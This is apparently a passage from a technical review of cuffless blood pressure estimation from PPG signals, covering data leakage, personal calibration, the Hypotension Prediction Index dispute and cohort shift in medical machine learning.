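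One of the cleaning rules discards a segment if the PPG and the arterial waveform have a correlation below 0.9 after alignment. Two clean recordings of the same pulse should look alike, so a mismatch suggests a disturbance. But a watch has no arterial waveform, so this rule can't be applied to its data. The rule may also remove patients whose finger pulse really differs from their pressure pulse, for instance because their vessels have contracted.

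### Segments are not patients

A formula shows how much precision a dataset loses when one person's segments resemble each other. Suppose a dataset has n segments, m from each person, and any two segments from the same person have a correlation of ρ. If all the segments were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single segment. The correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the data are as informative about the average as a smaller number of independent segments:

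effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 416,880 segments come from 1,158 people, or 360 per person. With a ρ of 0.8, the effective sample size is 416,880 / 288.2, or about 1,450.

Wang and colleagues' figures for PulseDB allow an estimate of ρ for the pressures themselves, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between people. Average systolic pressure varies between people with an SD of 17.2 mmHg, or a variance of 294. The within-person SD averages 11.9 mmHg but varies a good deal between patients, and allowing for that gives a within-person variance of about 180. This gives a ρ of 294 / (294 + 180), or 0.62, and an effective sample size of about 1,860.

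The effective sample size can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ, however many segments each person contributes. With a ρ of 0.8, ten segments from each of the 1,158 people would be equivalent to about 1,410 independent segments. Going from 360 to 720 segments per person would add less than one independent segment, while doubling the number of people would double the effective sample size.

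For their standard training and test sets, Wang and colleagues took exactly 400 segments from each person, or 67 minutes of clean recording. Of the 5,119 people available, 2,785 had that much. A lower requirement would have kept more people, which is better according to the formula. But the formula describes the precision of an average, and long recordings also show one person's pressure rising and falling. A model meant to track changes within a person can therefore learn more from extra segments than the formula implies.

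Wang and colleagues also showed the difference in an experiment. They trained a neural network on 360 segments from each of 2,506 people. After every pass through the data, they tested it on 40 other segments from each of these participants and on 279 new people. Over 100 passes, the error on the other segments from the training participants kept falling, but the error for the new people began to rise within the first 20, so further training helped only with people already in the training data.

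Some datasets don't include enough information to count the people in them. The UCI dataset, drawn from an older version of MIMIC, has no patient identifiers, and Wang and colleagues found studies that put the number of people in it at 942, 4,254 and 12,000.

### Smaller models and unlabelled signals

A model with fewer parameters has less capacity to memorize individual patients. In *End-to-end Automated Deep Neural Network Optimization for PPG-based Blood Pressure Estimation*, Carlucci, Pollo and colleagues (2026) shrank published networks to fit on a low-power chip. On recordings from 1,195 intensive care patients, a network with about 41,000 parameters had a diastolic MAE of 7.50 mmHg, against 7.99 for a published network with 92.5 million. On the smallest dataset, with 219 people, a classical method that works from measured pulse features did slightly better than the networks. Systolic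 errors remained large, with the best MAE on each of the four datasets between 11 and 16 mmHg.

Another remedy is to pretrain a network on PPG recordings that have no pressure label. These are far more plentiful, since almost every VitalDB patient has a PPG recording, including those without an arterial line. The network first learns a task that needs only the signal, such as filling in a hidden stretch of the waveform or recognizing that two stretches come from the same recording. The researchers then keep most of the network fixed and use the labelled patients to fit the last step, which maps the learned features to pressure. That step has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it should need fewer labels.

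The method assumes that features useful for the first task also carry information about pressure, which may not be true. A network can fill in a missing pulse by learning the person's heart rate and usual pulse shape, but two people with the same pulse shape can have different pressures. Potail and colleagues cite PaPaGei, a model that Pillai and colleagues pretrained on PPG for a range of physiological measurements, as a demonstration of the approach. They don't say how many arterial-line labels the approach would save.

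### Physiology as a training rule

Training can also penalize estimates that break a physiological rule, and checking the rule requires no label. *Physics-informed neural networks for modeling physiological time series* (Sel, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) did this with bioimpedance instead of light. A bioimpedance sensor passes a tiny current through the wrist or finger. Blood conducts better than the surrounding tissue, so the electrical resistance drops slightly as each pulse arrives.

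From every heartbeat they took three features: the size of the drop, the inverse of the delay between the main pulse and its reflection, and the heart rate. A network estimated pressure from these features and the waveform. Sel and colleagues then used the slope of the network's own output with respect to each feature to predict what it should estimate one beat later:

expected next estimate = current estimate + sum of (slope × change in feature)

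Suppose the current estimate is 120 mmHg, the slope for one feature is 2 mmHg per unit, and that feature rises by 3 units while the others stay the same. The expected next estimate is then 126 mmHg. If the network gives 130, the penalty is the squared difference, 16. Training minimizes the ordinary error on the labelled beats plus ten times the average penalty over all pairs of neighbouring beats, labelled or not.

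The "physics-informed" penalty assumes that the relation between features and pressure hardly changes from one beat to the next, but it contains no equation for arteries. The physiology comes from the choice of features. When Sel and colleagues replaced the three features with arbitrary values from inside the network, the root-mean-square systolic error was 1.9 times as large, and training failed for some participants.

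Sel and colleagues report that the method reduced the labelled data needed by a factor of about 15 on average. With the same few labels, the SD of the systolic error was 7.6 mmHg with the penalty and 14.4 mmHg without it. However, the setting was favourable. The 15 volunteers were between 19 and 31 years old, and all but one were men. Each model was trained and tested on the same person, and the labelled beats were scattered through the recording that also supplied the test data. They picked one labelled beat for every 1 mmHg of that person's pressure range, which is possible only after recording the whole range.

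Sel and colleagues also tested the model on people it had not seen, after adjusting it with four readings from each person. The SD of the systolic error rose to 12.1 mmHg, above the usual standard's limit of 8 mmHg but still lower than for the competing models. Two of the four readings were the person's lowest and highest pressures, and the researchers acknowledge that a real user could not identify these in advance.

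In *A Dual-Output Physiology-Informed Neural Network Architecture*, Aloui and Landry (2026) apply a similar idea to PPG and ECG. Their network must reproduce both the PPG signal and the pressure, using a four-constant curve that links the two in each person. They trained it on 15 minutes of data, compared with 30 for their reference model. Like the main experiment of Sel and colleagues, this pilot study builds a separate model for each person, so it reduces the recording time per person but doesn't show that fewer people are enough.

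### Simulated patients

A computer model of the heart and arteries can generate pulse waves for any number of virtual patients, with the exact pressure known for each. Researchers can also stiffen the artery wall in the model while keeping pressure constant, a comparison that hospital recordings rarely offer. The Pulse Wave Database covers more than 1,000 virtual people and has all three signals that PulseDB needed, but Wang and colleagues left it out because the data are simulated.

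A network trained this way learns the equations of the simulator. If those equations omit the effects of a loose strap or cold fingers, the network can't learn those effects, however many virtual patients it trains on. PulseDB contains only real patients, so researchers could use it to test whether training on simulated people reduces errors in real ones.

### Easier labels

Cuff readings can be taken from almost anyone. Potail and colleagues describe Aurora-BP, a dataset in which more than 1,000 people wore wrist sensors and had cuff readings taken in the laboratory and over 24 hours of daily life. Moulaeifard and colleagues had about as many people for training, but those people had been given anaesthetic drugs. The PPG-BP dataset has three 2.1-second segments and one cuff reading from each of 219 seated people. Each person's three segments share a label, so ρ for the labels is 1 and the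 effective sample size is 219.

A model trained on cuff readings learns to estimate what the cuff would show, including its systematic errors. The cuff's random errors average out over many people, so they only increase the number of labels needed. Suppose a model's errors against a perfect label have an SD of 15.3 mmHg, and the cuff adds random errors with an SD of 8 mmHg. The error variance rises from 234 to 298 mmHg², so training needs about 27% more people to learn the same relation with the same precision.

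Cuffs tend to overestimate low pressures, and a model trained on cuff readings would learn to do the same. More data would only make it reproduce this error more closely, because systematic errors do not average out. Testing the model against a cuff would not reveal the error, because the estimate and the reference would share it. A cuff also gives one number for many heartbeats, so its labels cannot teach a model how pressure changes from beat to beat, however large the dataset.

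Some finger cuffs measure blood pressure at every beat, and healthy volunteers can wear them. Sel and colleagues used one as their reference, and no one in their study had an arterial line, so the fifteenfold reduction they report is in finger-cuff labels.

### Personal calibration

Personal calibration produces the largest improvements. Carlucci and colleagues trained networks on one group of people, then continued the training on part of each new person's data. Potail and colleagues cite a resulting cut in error of up to 64%. The recordings came from 40 people, 36 of them healthy, with about 75 five-second segments each, and the reference was again a finger cuff. Carlucci and colleagues tested the networks on either the last fifth of each person's segments or a random fifth.

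| Segments used to adjust the model | How the test segments were chosen | Cut in systolic MAE | Cut in diastolic MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 60 | At random | 61.0% | 64.3% |
| About 60 | In order, after the others | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| About 15 | At random | 58.7% | 63.1% |
| About 15 | In order, after the others | 37.6% | 53.6% |

The 64% is the most favourable of the eight results. It applies to diastolic pressure, required 80% of each person's data, and came from choosing segments at random, which can put a test segment right next to one used for adjustment. The last row is closest to real use, where calibration is brief and comes first, but the whole recording still lasted only about six minutes. Carlucci and colleagues also note that the order of the segments is not clearly stated in the dataset.

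Much of the gain from calibration may come from knowing the person's usual pressure. *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation* (Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff, 2025) tested networks on PulseDB. The best systolic MAE was 13.9 mmHg for new people and 9.0 mmHg when the training data included other segments from the same people. The within-person SD of systolic pressure in PulseDB averages 11.9 mmHg. If pressures within a person are roughly normally distributed, always predicting that person's average, without using the light signal, would give an MAE of about 0.80 × 11.9, or 9.5 mmHg. For diastolic pressure, the same rule gives about 5.2 mmHg, compared with the network's 5.8. The comparison is approximate because the SDs cover everyone in PulseDB, not only the people in the test, but it suggests that the calibrated network added little to the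 person's average.

Calibration also passes on errors in the readings it uses. If a single cuff reading is 8 mmHg too high, a model that uses it as the person's baseline will start 8 mmHg too high. Averaging four readings halves the typical random error if the errors are independent, but does not reduce systematic error. The relation between signal and pressure also drifts, so the person needs new readings from time to time.

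According to Potail and colleagues, most cuffless systems still depend partly on readings from the cuff they were meant to replace. Similarly, if a model needs arterial-line readings from each patient before its estimates are accurate enough, every patient still needs the puncture, and the model can at most let staff remove the line sooner.

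## Tests on archived hospital recordings

Most of the blood pressure errors quoted so far come from studies that use recordings a hospital stored during routine care. Researchers train a model on most of the segments and test it on the rest. With small datasets, they often use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The design is probably popular largely because researchers don't have to recruit patients or build a device.

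The test set represents the people who will use the model later only if nothing in it has influenced the training. Leakage, the transfer of information from the test set into training, usually makes a model look more accurate than it is.

### The same patients on both sides

Archives hold many segments from each patient. A record-wise split assigns records or segments at random, so many patients appear in both the training and test sets. A subject-wise split assigns patients instead, so all of a patient's recordings go into the same set.

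A record-wise split can put pulses from the same patient in both the training and test sets. Pulse shape differs enough between people to identify them, so a network can learn which patient a pulse belongs to and return the pressure that patient had in training. Its estimates are then accurate on the test set but not for new patients.

Ibtehaz, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *PPG2ABP*, described a network that turns a PPG recording into a complete arterial pressure waveform, with a systolic MAE of 5.73 mmHg. They reported training it on three of the four parts of the UCI dataset and testing it on the fourth, and wrote that this kept patients apart because the files list each patient's records in sequence. Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram*, inspected the published code and found that it instead cut each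 record of about six minutes into ten-second windows, each overlapping the next by five seconds, then divided the windows at random between training and test sets. Many test windows therefore shared half their signal with a training window.

Mehta and colleagues then ran the same network on three splits of the data into training and test sets. When no patient appeared in both sets, the standard deviation of the systolic errors was 23.1 mmHg. When different records from the same patient could appear in both, it was 16.2 mmHg. With the overlapping windows of the published code, it was 8.0 mmHg, the most that the usual standard for blood pressure devices allows.

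In a check of 22 earlier studies, eight had training and test sets that shared patients or stretches of signal, and six gave too little information to tell. The remaining eight used different patients for training and testing, but six had small test sets and the other two had discarded patients' highest and lowest pressures.

Researchers define leakage differently, so a claim that a study has none needs close reading. *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements*, a review, counts leakage only when the training and test sets contain data from the same person within the same 24 hours. Under that definition, training a model on a patient's Monday recording and testing it on Wednesday's is not leakage. This is a fair test of a personally calibrated device, but it does not measure accuracy in patients the model was not trained on.

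### Neighbouring seconds

Information can leak between training and test windows even when they don't overlap, because blood pressure changes little over a few seconds. Fritzsche and Senner (2026), in *The role of dataset integrity, calibration and signal quality*, cut a 30-second segment from one intensive care patient into non-overlapping two-second windows. The SD of systolic pressure was 0.76 mmHg across these windows, compared with 14.5 mmHg across one patient's 30 separate segments. A model that matches a test window to its neighbour in the training set will therefore usually be within 1 or 2 mmHg, even if it has learned nothing about how pulse shape relates to pressure.

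Fritzsche and Senner used recordings from about 1,500 patients to retrain and test two published networks whose estimates had reportedly correlated with systolic pressure at about 0.97. With a subject-wise split, which keeps each patient's recordings in either the training or the test set, they could not reproduce the high correlations or low errors. When they let windows from the same patients appear in both sets, the networks came close to the published performance. The experiment's data and filtering also differed from those of the original studies, so leakage may not explain the whole difference in performance.

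Comparing large and small versions of the networks gives cleaner evidence, since both versions used the same data. The two original networks had about 2.1 million and 59 million parameters, and the reduced versions had 130,000 and 1.1 million. When the training and test sets shared patients, shrinking the networks raised the systolic MAE by 2.4 and 3.8 mmHg. When the sets had no patients in common, shrinking them lowered it by 0.3 and 0.5 mmHg, so the larger networks had evidently used their extra parameters to memorize patients.

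Models with personal calibration also need a split in time, with the test at the end of the recording, but a short recording still makes the task too easy. Mehta and colleagues averaged the pressure in the first three windows of each six-minute record and used that average as the estimate for the rest. The SD of the errors was 8.6 mmHg, compared with 9.8 mmHg for a neural network corrected with a reading from the first window. In longer recordings, the corrected network maintained its accuracy for the first few days, and then its errors rose steeply.

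### Most models barely beat a fixed guess

In *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram*, González, Hsieh and Chen (2023) compared 11 models on four public datasets with the same cleaning rules and no personal calibration. They kept patients in the training set out of the test set where the data allowed it. They divided each model's mean absolute error (MAE) by the MAE of always guessing the training average, so 100% means the model was no better than that guess.

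| Dataset | People | Systolic MAE of the fixed guess | Systolic MAE of the best model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors (intensive care, Boston) | 1,195 | 17.6 | 15.6 | 89% |
| UCI (intensive care, Boston) | unknown | 17.6 | 16.6 | 94% |
| BCG (mostly healthy volunteers) | 40 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 93% |
| PPG-BP (seated, cuff readings) | 218 | 16.4 | 13.1 | 80% |

These are the best results on each dataset, and several models did worse than the fixed guess. On the Sensors data, the best model explained about 19% of the variance in systolic pressure. The UCI figure may overstate the models' accuracy, because the dataset has no patient identifiers and González and colleagues could only hold out one of its four parts at a time. The fixed guess's errors on UCI had an SD of 21.9 mmHg. The PPG2ABP network's errors on new patients from the same hospital's archive had an SD of 23.1 mmHg, so it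 probably did no better than guessing.

Relative to the guess, the models did slightly worse on BCG than on Sensors, even though the best MAE is 4 mmHg lower on BCG. The lower MAE is misleading because the BCG volunteers' pressures varied less, which made them easier to guess.

When González and colleagues repeated some of the tests with patients shared between the training and test sets, some ratios on UCI and BCG fell from between 92% and 98% to below 60%. The effect was smaller on the other two datasets. This fits the explanation based on neighbouring seconds, because UCI and BCG contain long runs of consecutive segments, whereas Sensors contains only two 15-second stretches from each record, five minutes apart.

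### Leakage through preprocessing

Researchers clean and rescale signals before training, and these steps can carry information across a correct split. Ibtehaz and colleagues rescaled every pressure to lie between 0 and 1:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

In one study, the researchers scaled the pressures using the minimum and maximum of the whole dataset, including the test recordings, which gave the model information about the test pressures. This probably had little effect on the results, because they had already limited the data to 50 to 200 mmHg and the training set alone would have had nearly the same extremes. Potail and colleagues' general rule is to calculate scaling constants, choose features and set quality thresholds using only the training data.

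Using the reference measurement to choose which test segments to keep does more harm. Researchers often discard unusually high or low pressures as improbable. Mehta and colleagues trained one network on three ranges of systolic pressure. The SD of its errors was 15.8 mmHg for pressures from 65 to 200 mmHg, 14.0 for 75 to 165, and 12.4 for 75 to 150. The last range excludes everyone with moderate or severe hypertension, which begins at 160 mmHg. A watch can't exclude these people, because it would need their pressure to identify them.

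Selecting readings by pressure can also make a test harder. Fritzsche and Senner removed many near-average readings from their test sets until at least 5% of systolic pressures were 160 mmHg or above and at least 5% were 100 mmHg or below, as device standards require. Their error figures describe that mixture and not the original patients, but they give more weight to the pressures that matter for treatment.

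Filtering by signal quality is more defensible, since a watch can measure the quality of its own signal, but it leaves gaps in the readings. Mehta and colleagues kept only segments in which the pulse repeated itself regularly. As they tightened this requirement step by step, the network's performance improved by about 30% and the dataset shrank by 63%. One of the studies they reviewed had used less than 5% of the available recordings. Studies that filter this way should report the rejection rate alongside the error, because a monitor that is accurate for one minute in twenty is of little use to an anaesthetist.

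### Why falling errors do not show progress

Read by date, the six studies that Potail and colleagues graded suggest a field that has nearly solved its problem.

| Study | Reported systolic error (mmHg) | Did the split keep test patients out of training? |
|---|---|---|
| Kachuee and colleagues (2017) | 11.17 | Not reported |
| Slapničar and colleagues (2019) | 9.43 | Yes, leaving out one patient at a time |
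| Ibtehaz and colleagues (2022) | 5.73 | No, according to the published code |
| Pan and colleagues (2024) | 2.16 | Not reported |
| Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) | 1.88 | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 3.80 | Only in an extra test on 26 people |

The two lowest errors come from studies that did not report whether they kept training and test patients separate. An average error near 2 mmHg is closer to the variation within half a minute of one patient's recording than to the differences between patients. Leakage between neighbouring windows would produce this result, although the result does not prove that leakage occurred. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on a separate group but reported only correlations for it, 0.96 for systolic and 0.74 for diastolic pressure, which do not show the size of the errors.

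Even the one study with a subject-wise split, by Slapničar and colleagues, is open to question. González and colleagues found its handling of patients' data unclear, and cite it as an example of treating patients shared between the training and test sets as a form of calibration. When they retrained the same type of network on the Sensors data without calibration, its systolic MAE was 17.8 mmHg, slightly worse than the fixed guess.

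The studies also used different patients, pressure ranges and error summaries. Fritzsche and Senner point out that the original papers on the two networks they retrained compared the wrong SD with the device standard. The standard limits the SD of the signed errors, but the papers reported the SD of the absolute errors, which is smaller. One network had an MAE of 3.21 mmHg and an SD of absolute errors of 3.35 mmHg. The SD of its signed errors could be as high as √(3.21² + 3.35²), or 4.6 mmHg. At that value, the network would still have met the limit of 8 mmHg, but the published SD would be more than a quarter too low.

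### Choosing cases by their outcome

A study can separate patients properly and still mislead through the moments it selects. The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) is a commercial score from 0 to 100 that warns staff when a patient's mean arterial pressure is likely to fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. It uses an arterial pressure waveform, so it does not replace the catheter, but the dispute over its training data applies to any model that learns from stored recordings.

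Researchers usually grade forecasts of hypotension by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen moment before an event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen moment without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect forecast gives 1. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, cite a pooled AUC of 0.89 for Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) warnings 5 to 15 minutes ahead. They also argue that the developers created a form of leakage by selecting training data according to whether hypotension followed. As a result, they say, the model mostly learned that hypotension tends to follow blood pressure that is already fairly low.

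Suppose, for example, that of every 100 moments when a patient's mean pressure is 72, 30 lead to hypotension within 15 minutes. A researcher uses the minutes before each episode as examples of danger, and only long stretches with pressure above 75 as examples of safety. The 70 harmless moments at 72 fit neither description, so the researcher leaves them out. Every remaining example at 72 precedes hypotension, so the model learns that 72 means danger, and this appears correct on a test set selected the same way. At the bedside, 70 of every 100 alarms at that pressure would be false.

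In a study of 100 surgical patients, the rank correlation between the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) and current mean arterial pressure was 0.99, so sorting the readings by either would put them in almost the same order. HPI passes 85, the recommended alarm level, when mean pressure falls to about 71 to 73 mmHg. Several studies found that HPI and current pressure predicted hypotension equally well whatever alarm level they chose.

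Estimates of false alarms vary more. Hypotension followed only 13% of alarms in the first independent study and about 30% in two larger ones. Those figures may understate HPI's accuracy, because an alarm counts as false if staff respond to it and prevent the hypotension. In a study that hid the score from staff, hypotension followed 62% of alarms.

Supporters can also cite a meta-analysis of 12 studies, which found that patients monitored with HPI may have fewer, shorter and milder episodes of low blood pressure, particularly when staff follow a set treatment plan. Michard and colleagues respond that an ordinary pressure alarm set at about 72 mmHg might achieve the same. They add that a trial with more than 900 patients found no reduction in kidney injury or other complications.

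*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the two predictors on recordings from 91 surgical patients with 448 episodes of hypotension. Staff had not seen the hypotension prediction index (HPI) scores. The monitor sounds an alert when HPI reaches 85 and shows a pop-up if it stays there for 40 seconds.

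| Alarm | Average warning (minutes) | Episodes missed | Alarms followed by hypotension |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPI at 85, immediately | 2.4 | 1.1% | 31% |
| HPI at 85 for 40 seconds | 2.6 | 1.1% | 56% |
| Mean pressure below 72 | 2.2 | 0.8% | 27% |
| Mean pressure below 75 | 3.5 | 3.0% | 20% |

The immediate HPI alert performed much like an alarm at 72 mmHg. The pop-up, which waits 40 seconds, was clearly better, with far fewer false alarms, and Rellum and colleagues think it may be preferable to hospitals' current pressure alarms. But the differences largely disappeared when they added the same delay to the pressure alarm, so the pop-up's advantage came largely from the delay, which needs no machine learning. No one has yet tested whether the two alarms would lead to equally good care.

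Another reply is that the criticism does not apply to some comparisons. In *A comparison between invasive and noninvasive measurement of the Hypotension Prediction Index*, Rellum, Kho and colleagues (2024) computed the score from an arterial line and from a finger cuff in the same patients, and the AUCs were 0.94 and 0.95, respectively. They argue that any overestimate affects both versions alike. That is reasonable for choosing between the sensors, but it does not show whether either version adds information beyond the pressure reading.

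A high AUC can also come from counting thousands of readings from a few long episodes, which makes a forecast look far more useful than it is. In *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, Monard, Ferlay and colleagues (2026) followed 40 intensive care patients on continuous dialysis and hid the scores from staff. The events to be predicted were hypotension and other signs of unstable circulation. Scored every 20 seconds, HPI had an AUC of 0.89, and 55% of its alarms were followed by an event within 15 minutes. However, the average warning was 103 seconds, and mean pressure was already 63.4 mmHg at the time of the correct alarms. Of the 147 alarms that came after an hour without one, 33 (22%) were followed by a new event.

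### What the stored signals contain

Archived recordings are better suited to the narrower question of how much information about pressure a signal contains. No model can distinguish two patients, or two moments, using a signal that looks the same in both. Mehta and colleagues searched intensive care recordings for pairs of two-second PPG windows that had nearly the same shape but systolic pressures more than 8 mmHg apart. They found such a pair within the same patient for 33% of windows, compared with less than 1% when they ran the same search for heart rate, which PPG measures well.

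Mehta and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Standard pulse measurements reduced uncertainty about systolic pressure by 9.5%, and features a network learned from the waveform reduced it by 12.9%. The learned features reduced uncertainty about heart rate by 92%. The researchers do not conclude that the task is impossible, since better sensors or additional signals might help. Their estimates also depend on the features they chose.

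Fritzsche and Senner gave their networks the arterial waveform instead of PPG, rescaling it for each patient so that the networks could not read the pressure directly from it. After three calibration readings, two of the three networks met the device standard for systolic pressure, which none had done with PPG. PPG therefore seems to lose information that the arterial waveform retains. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because rescaling by patient can still reveal which of that patient's segments had higher pressure.

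Some of the information in PPG may not reflect current blood pressure. Older people tend to have stiffer arteries and higher blood pressure, so a network could beat the fixed guess across patients by estimating age, but it would miss a sudden fall in one patient's pressure. To detect this, researchers have to report how well a model follows changes within each person, separately from its error across people.

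Even with a subject-wise split, the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, with the same monitors and the same practices for deciding who gets an arterial line, so a low error does not show that the model will work elsewhere. A high error is more conclusive, because a model that cannot beat a fixed guess on new patients from its own hospital is unlikely to work in a wrist device worn by other people. Researchers can find this out before anyone has to wear the device.

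## Tests on patients from other hospitals and settings

An external test runs a finished model on data collected independently of its training data, often at another hospital or outside hospitals. Models often do worse on these tests, commonly because of cohort shift, a difference between the patients in the training data and those whose blood pressure, oxygen or coronary flow the model later estimates.

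### Three kinds of shift

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by what changes between two groups and what stays the same. In a covariate shift, the mix of signals changes but each signal still corresponds to the same outcomes, as when a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones. In a label shift, the mix of outcomes changes but each outcome still produces the same signals. In a concept shift, the same signal corresponds to a different outcome.

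A label shift sounds harmless, but it changes what a signal implies. Suppose a certain pulse shape appears in 60% of people with high blood pressure and 20% of everyone else. If a share p of a group has high pressure, then among the people with that shape

share with high pressure = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.2(1 − p))

Suppose a finding is three times as likely in people with high pressure as in people without it. On a ward where half the patients have high pressure, a patient with the finding has a 75% chance of having high pressure. In a town where 10% of people have high pressure, a person with the finding has a 25% chance. A model that learned the first figure would badly overestimate the risk in the town, although arteries work the same way in both places. Anyone who knows how common high pressure is in the new group can correct the error.

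Butler and colleagues list a change of equipment separately because recordings can differ even when the patients are the same. In healthcare, several of these changes usually happen together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a model's errors.

### Who gets a catheter

Patients have arterial-line labels only if a doctor decided to insert the line. Suppose 1,000 patients have light signals (PPG) that look the same to a model, and 100 of them have high blood pressure. Doctors have also seen cuff readings and diagnoses, so they catheterise half of those 100 and 5% of the other 900. The labelled data then contain 50 patients with high pressure and 45 without, so the model learns a risk of 50/95, or 53%. A test on other catheterised patients would confirm that figure, but the true risk among all 1,000 is 10%.

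The size of the error depends on how differently doctors treat the two groups:

learned odds = true odds × (catheterisation rate with high pressure / catheterisation rate without)

Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio of rates is 10, so the learned odds are 10 to 9. If doctors had catheterised 5% of both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the model would have learned the correct 10%. The learned relationship therefore holds for patients without a line only if the decision to catheterise depended on nothing but the model's inputs and chance. The error can also go the other way. In intensive care, doctors often insert a line because pressure is dangerously low, so a model may learn to associate a signal with lower pressures than the same signal indicates in other patients.

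*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) illustrates the condition with simulated scans from which a model estimates tumour size. Discarding noisy scans does not change the relation the model learns, because the noise is visible in the scans themselves. But leaving out patients who had a low dose of contrast dye distorts that relation, because the dose changes the scan and is not among the model's inputs. By the same reasoning, a blood pressure model would be safer if its inputs included the cuff readings and diagnoses that the doctors acted on.

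Patients without a reference measurement may still be sick. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that doctors tested too many patients for heart attacks and missed others who should have been tested. The doctors gave too much weight to striking signs such as chest pain. A comparison of shifts that differed in how readily staff ordered tests confirmed the result.

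Knowledge from outside the labelled data can help. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) uses the overall prevalence of the disease and an assumption that only a limited set of patient features leads doctors to depart from testing by risk. In the example above, data from the labelled patients alone are not enough to calculate the ratio of catheterisation rates, which was 10. But if that ratio were the same for every signal, adding a survey of how many patients have high pressure would be enough, because only one ratio would make the corrected risks add up to the survey's total.

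Some patients never receive a reference measurement. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the cases that experts find easiest can be entirely missing from the labelled data, so a model can only extrapolate to them. Coronary pressure-wire data have a similar gap, since a cardiologist has little reason to measure a plainly trivial narrowing. This hardly affects the QFR formula, but it does affect tests of QFR, which include only arteries that a cardiologist chose to measure. If the missing arteries are mostly far from the treatment threshold, those tests understate how often QFR and the wire would agree across all arteries.

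### Reweighting

The usual correction for cohort shift is to make the training data resemble the new group by giving each training example a weight:

weight = share of such patients in the new group / share in the training data

Suppose 20% of the labelled patients are under 50, but 60% of the people who will wear the device are. The younger patients get a weight of 3 and the older ones a weight of 0.5, so an error on a younger patient counts six times as much during training. Calculating these weights requires no blood pressure readings from the new group, but using them makes the estimates less precise. With these weights, 1,000 labelled patients are about as informative as 500 patients with equal weights.

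Dockès and colleagues tested reweighting on UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked, then tested them on 9,000 participants with a different mix of ages. Reweighting helped a simple linear model but made a more flexible one worse. The flexible model had already learned a relation that held for young and old, so the weights only added noise. It also did better than the linear model whether or not the age mix changed, so a simpler model is not necessarily safer for new patients.

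If nobody in the training data is under 50, the formula divides by zero, and no weighting can supply the missing information. The same is true of patients whom doctors never catheterise. Reweighting by signal would not correct the 53% either, because all 95 labelled patients in that example have the same signal and would receive the same weight. The proportion with high pressure would still be 50 of 95.

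Butler and colleagues use a hypothetical example to describe another kind of failure. A model that predicts sepsis works well at the hospital that developed it but poorly at a second one. Reweighting barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different data for the same patient. The right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

### From intensive care to a quiet room, and back

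Weber-Boisvert, Gosselin and Sandberg (2023), in *Intensive care photoplethysmogram datasets and machine-learning for blood pressure estimation*, tested whether what a model learns from intensive care patients also applies to other people. They used the UCI dataset, which comes from intensive care, and PPG-BP, whose participants rested for ten minutes in a private room before having their blood pressure measured with an arm cuff. They computed 31 measurements of each pulse, such as its width and the timing of its peaks, and trained the same type of model on each dataset. Both training and scoring gave extra weight to very high and very low pressures.

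| Trained on | Tested on | R² | Correlation | Systolic MAE (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG-BP | PPG-BP, new people | 0.63 | 0.63 | 14.0 |
| PPG-BP | UCI | −0.07 | 0.09 | 21.0 |
| UCI | UCI, held-out records | 0.31 | 0.42 | 16.7 |
| UCI | PPG-BP | 0.12 | 0.45 | 16.7 |

R², the share of the variance explained, is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and negative for one that does worse. The model trained in the quiet room was useless in intensive care. The result in the other direction is less clear, because R² fell from 0.31 to 0.12 but the MAE was unchanged and the correlation was slightly higher. This model's estimates still separated higher from lower pressures to a modest extent. However, their SD was only 5.7 mmHg, compared with about 20 for the pressures themselves, so in practice the model was close to a fixed guess.

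The R² values on familiar data overstate performance. In an ordinary calculation, R² can't exceed the square of the correlation, which would cap the first value at 0.40 and the third at 0.18. The extra weight on extreme pressures probably explains why the reported values are higher. The held-out UCI records may also include patients from the training set.

Eight pulse measurements had correlations above 0.40 with systolic pressure in PPG-BP, but none reached 0.10 in UCI. One measure of the pulse's curvature was positively correlated with systolic pressure in UCI (0.24) and negatively correlated in PPG-BP (−0.28). That looks like a concept shift, but the mix of patients may be partly responsible. In UCI, 35% of pulses had an unusual shape near the peak, compared with 5% in PPG-BP, and these pulses were associated with systolic pressures 10.7 mmHg lower on average. Weber-Boisvert and colleagues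 suggest that clusters of similar patients produced the reversed relation.

Drugs and illness could explain the differences. More than a quarter of the UCI segments had a heart rate above 90 beats per minute, compared with 8% in PPG-BP. But the datasets also used different sensors, and PPG-BP's reference pressure came from a cuff instead of an arterial line. The cuff reading and the light signal were up to three minutes apart. The experiment can't separate these causes.

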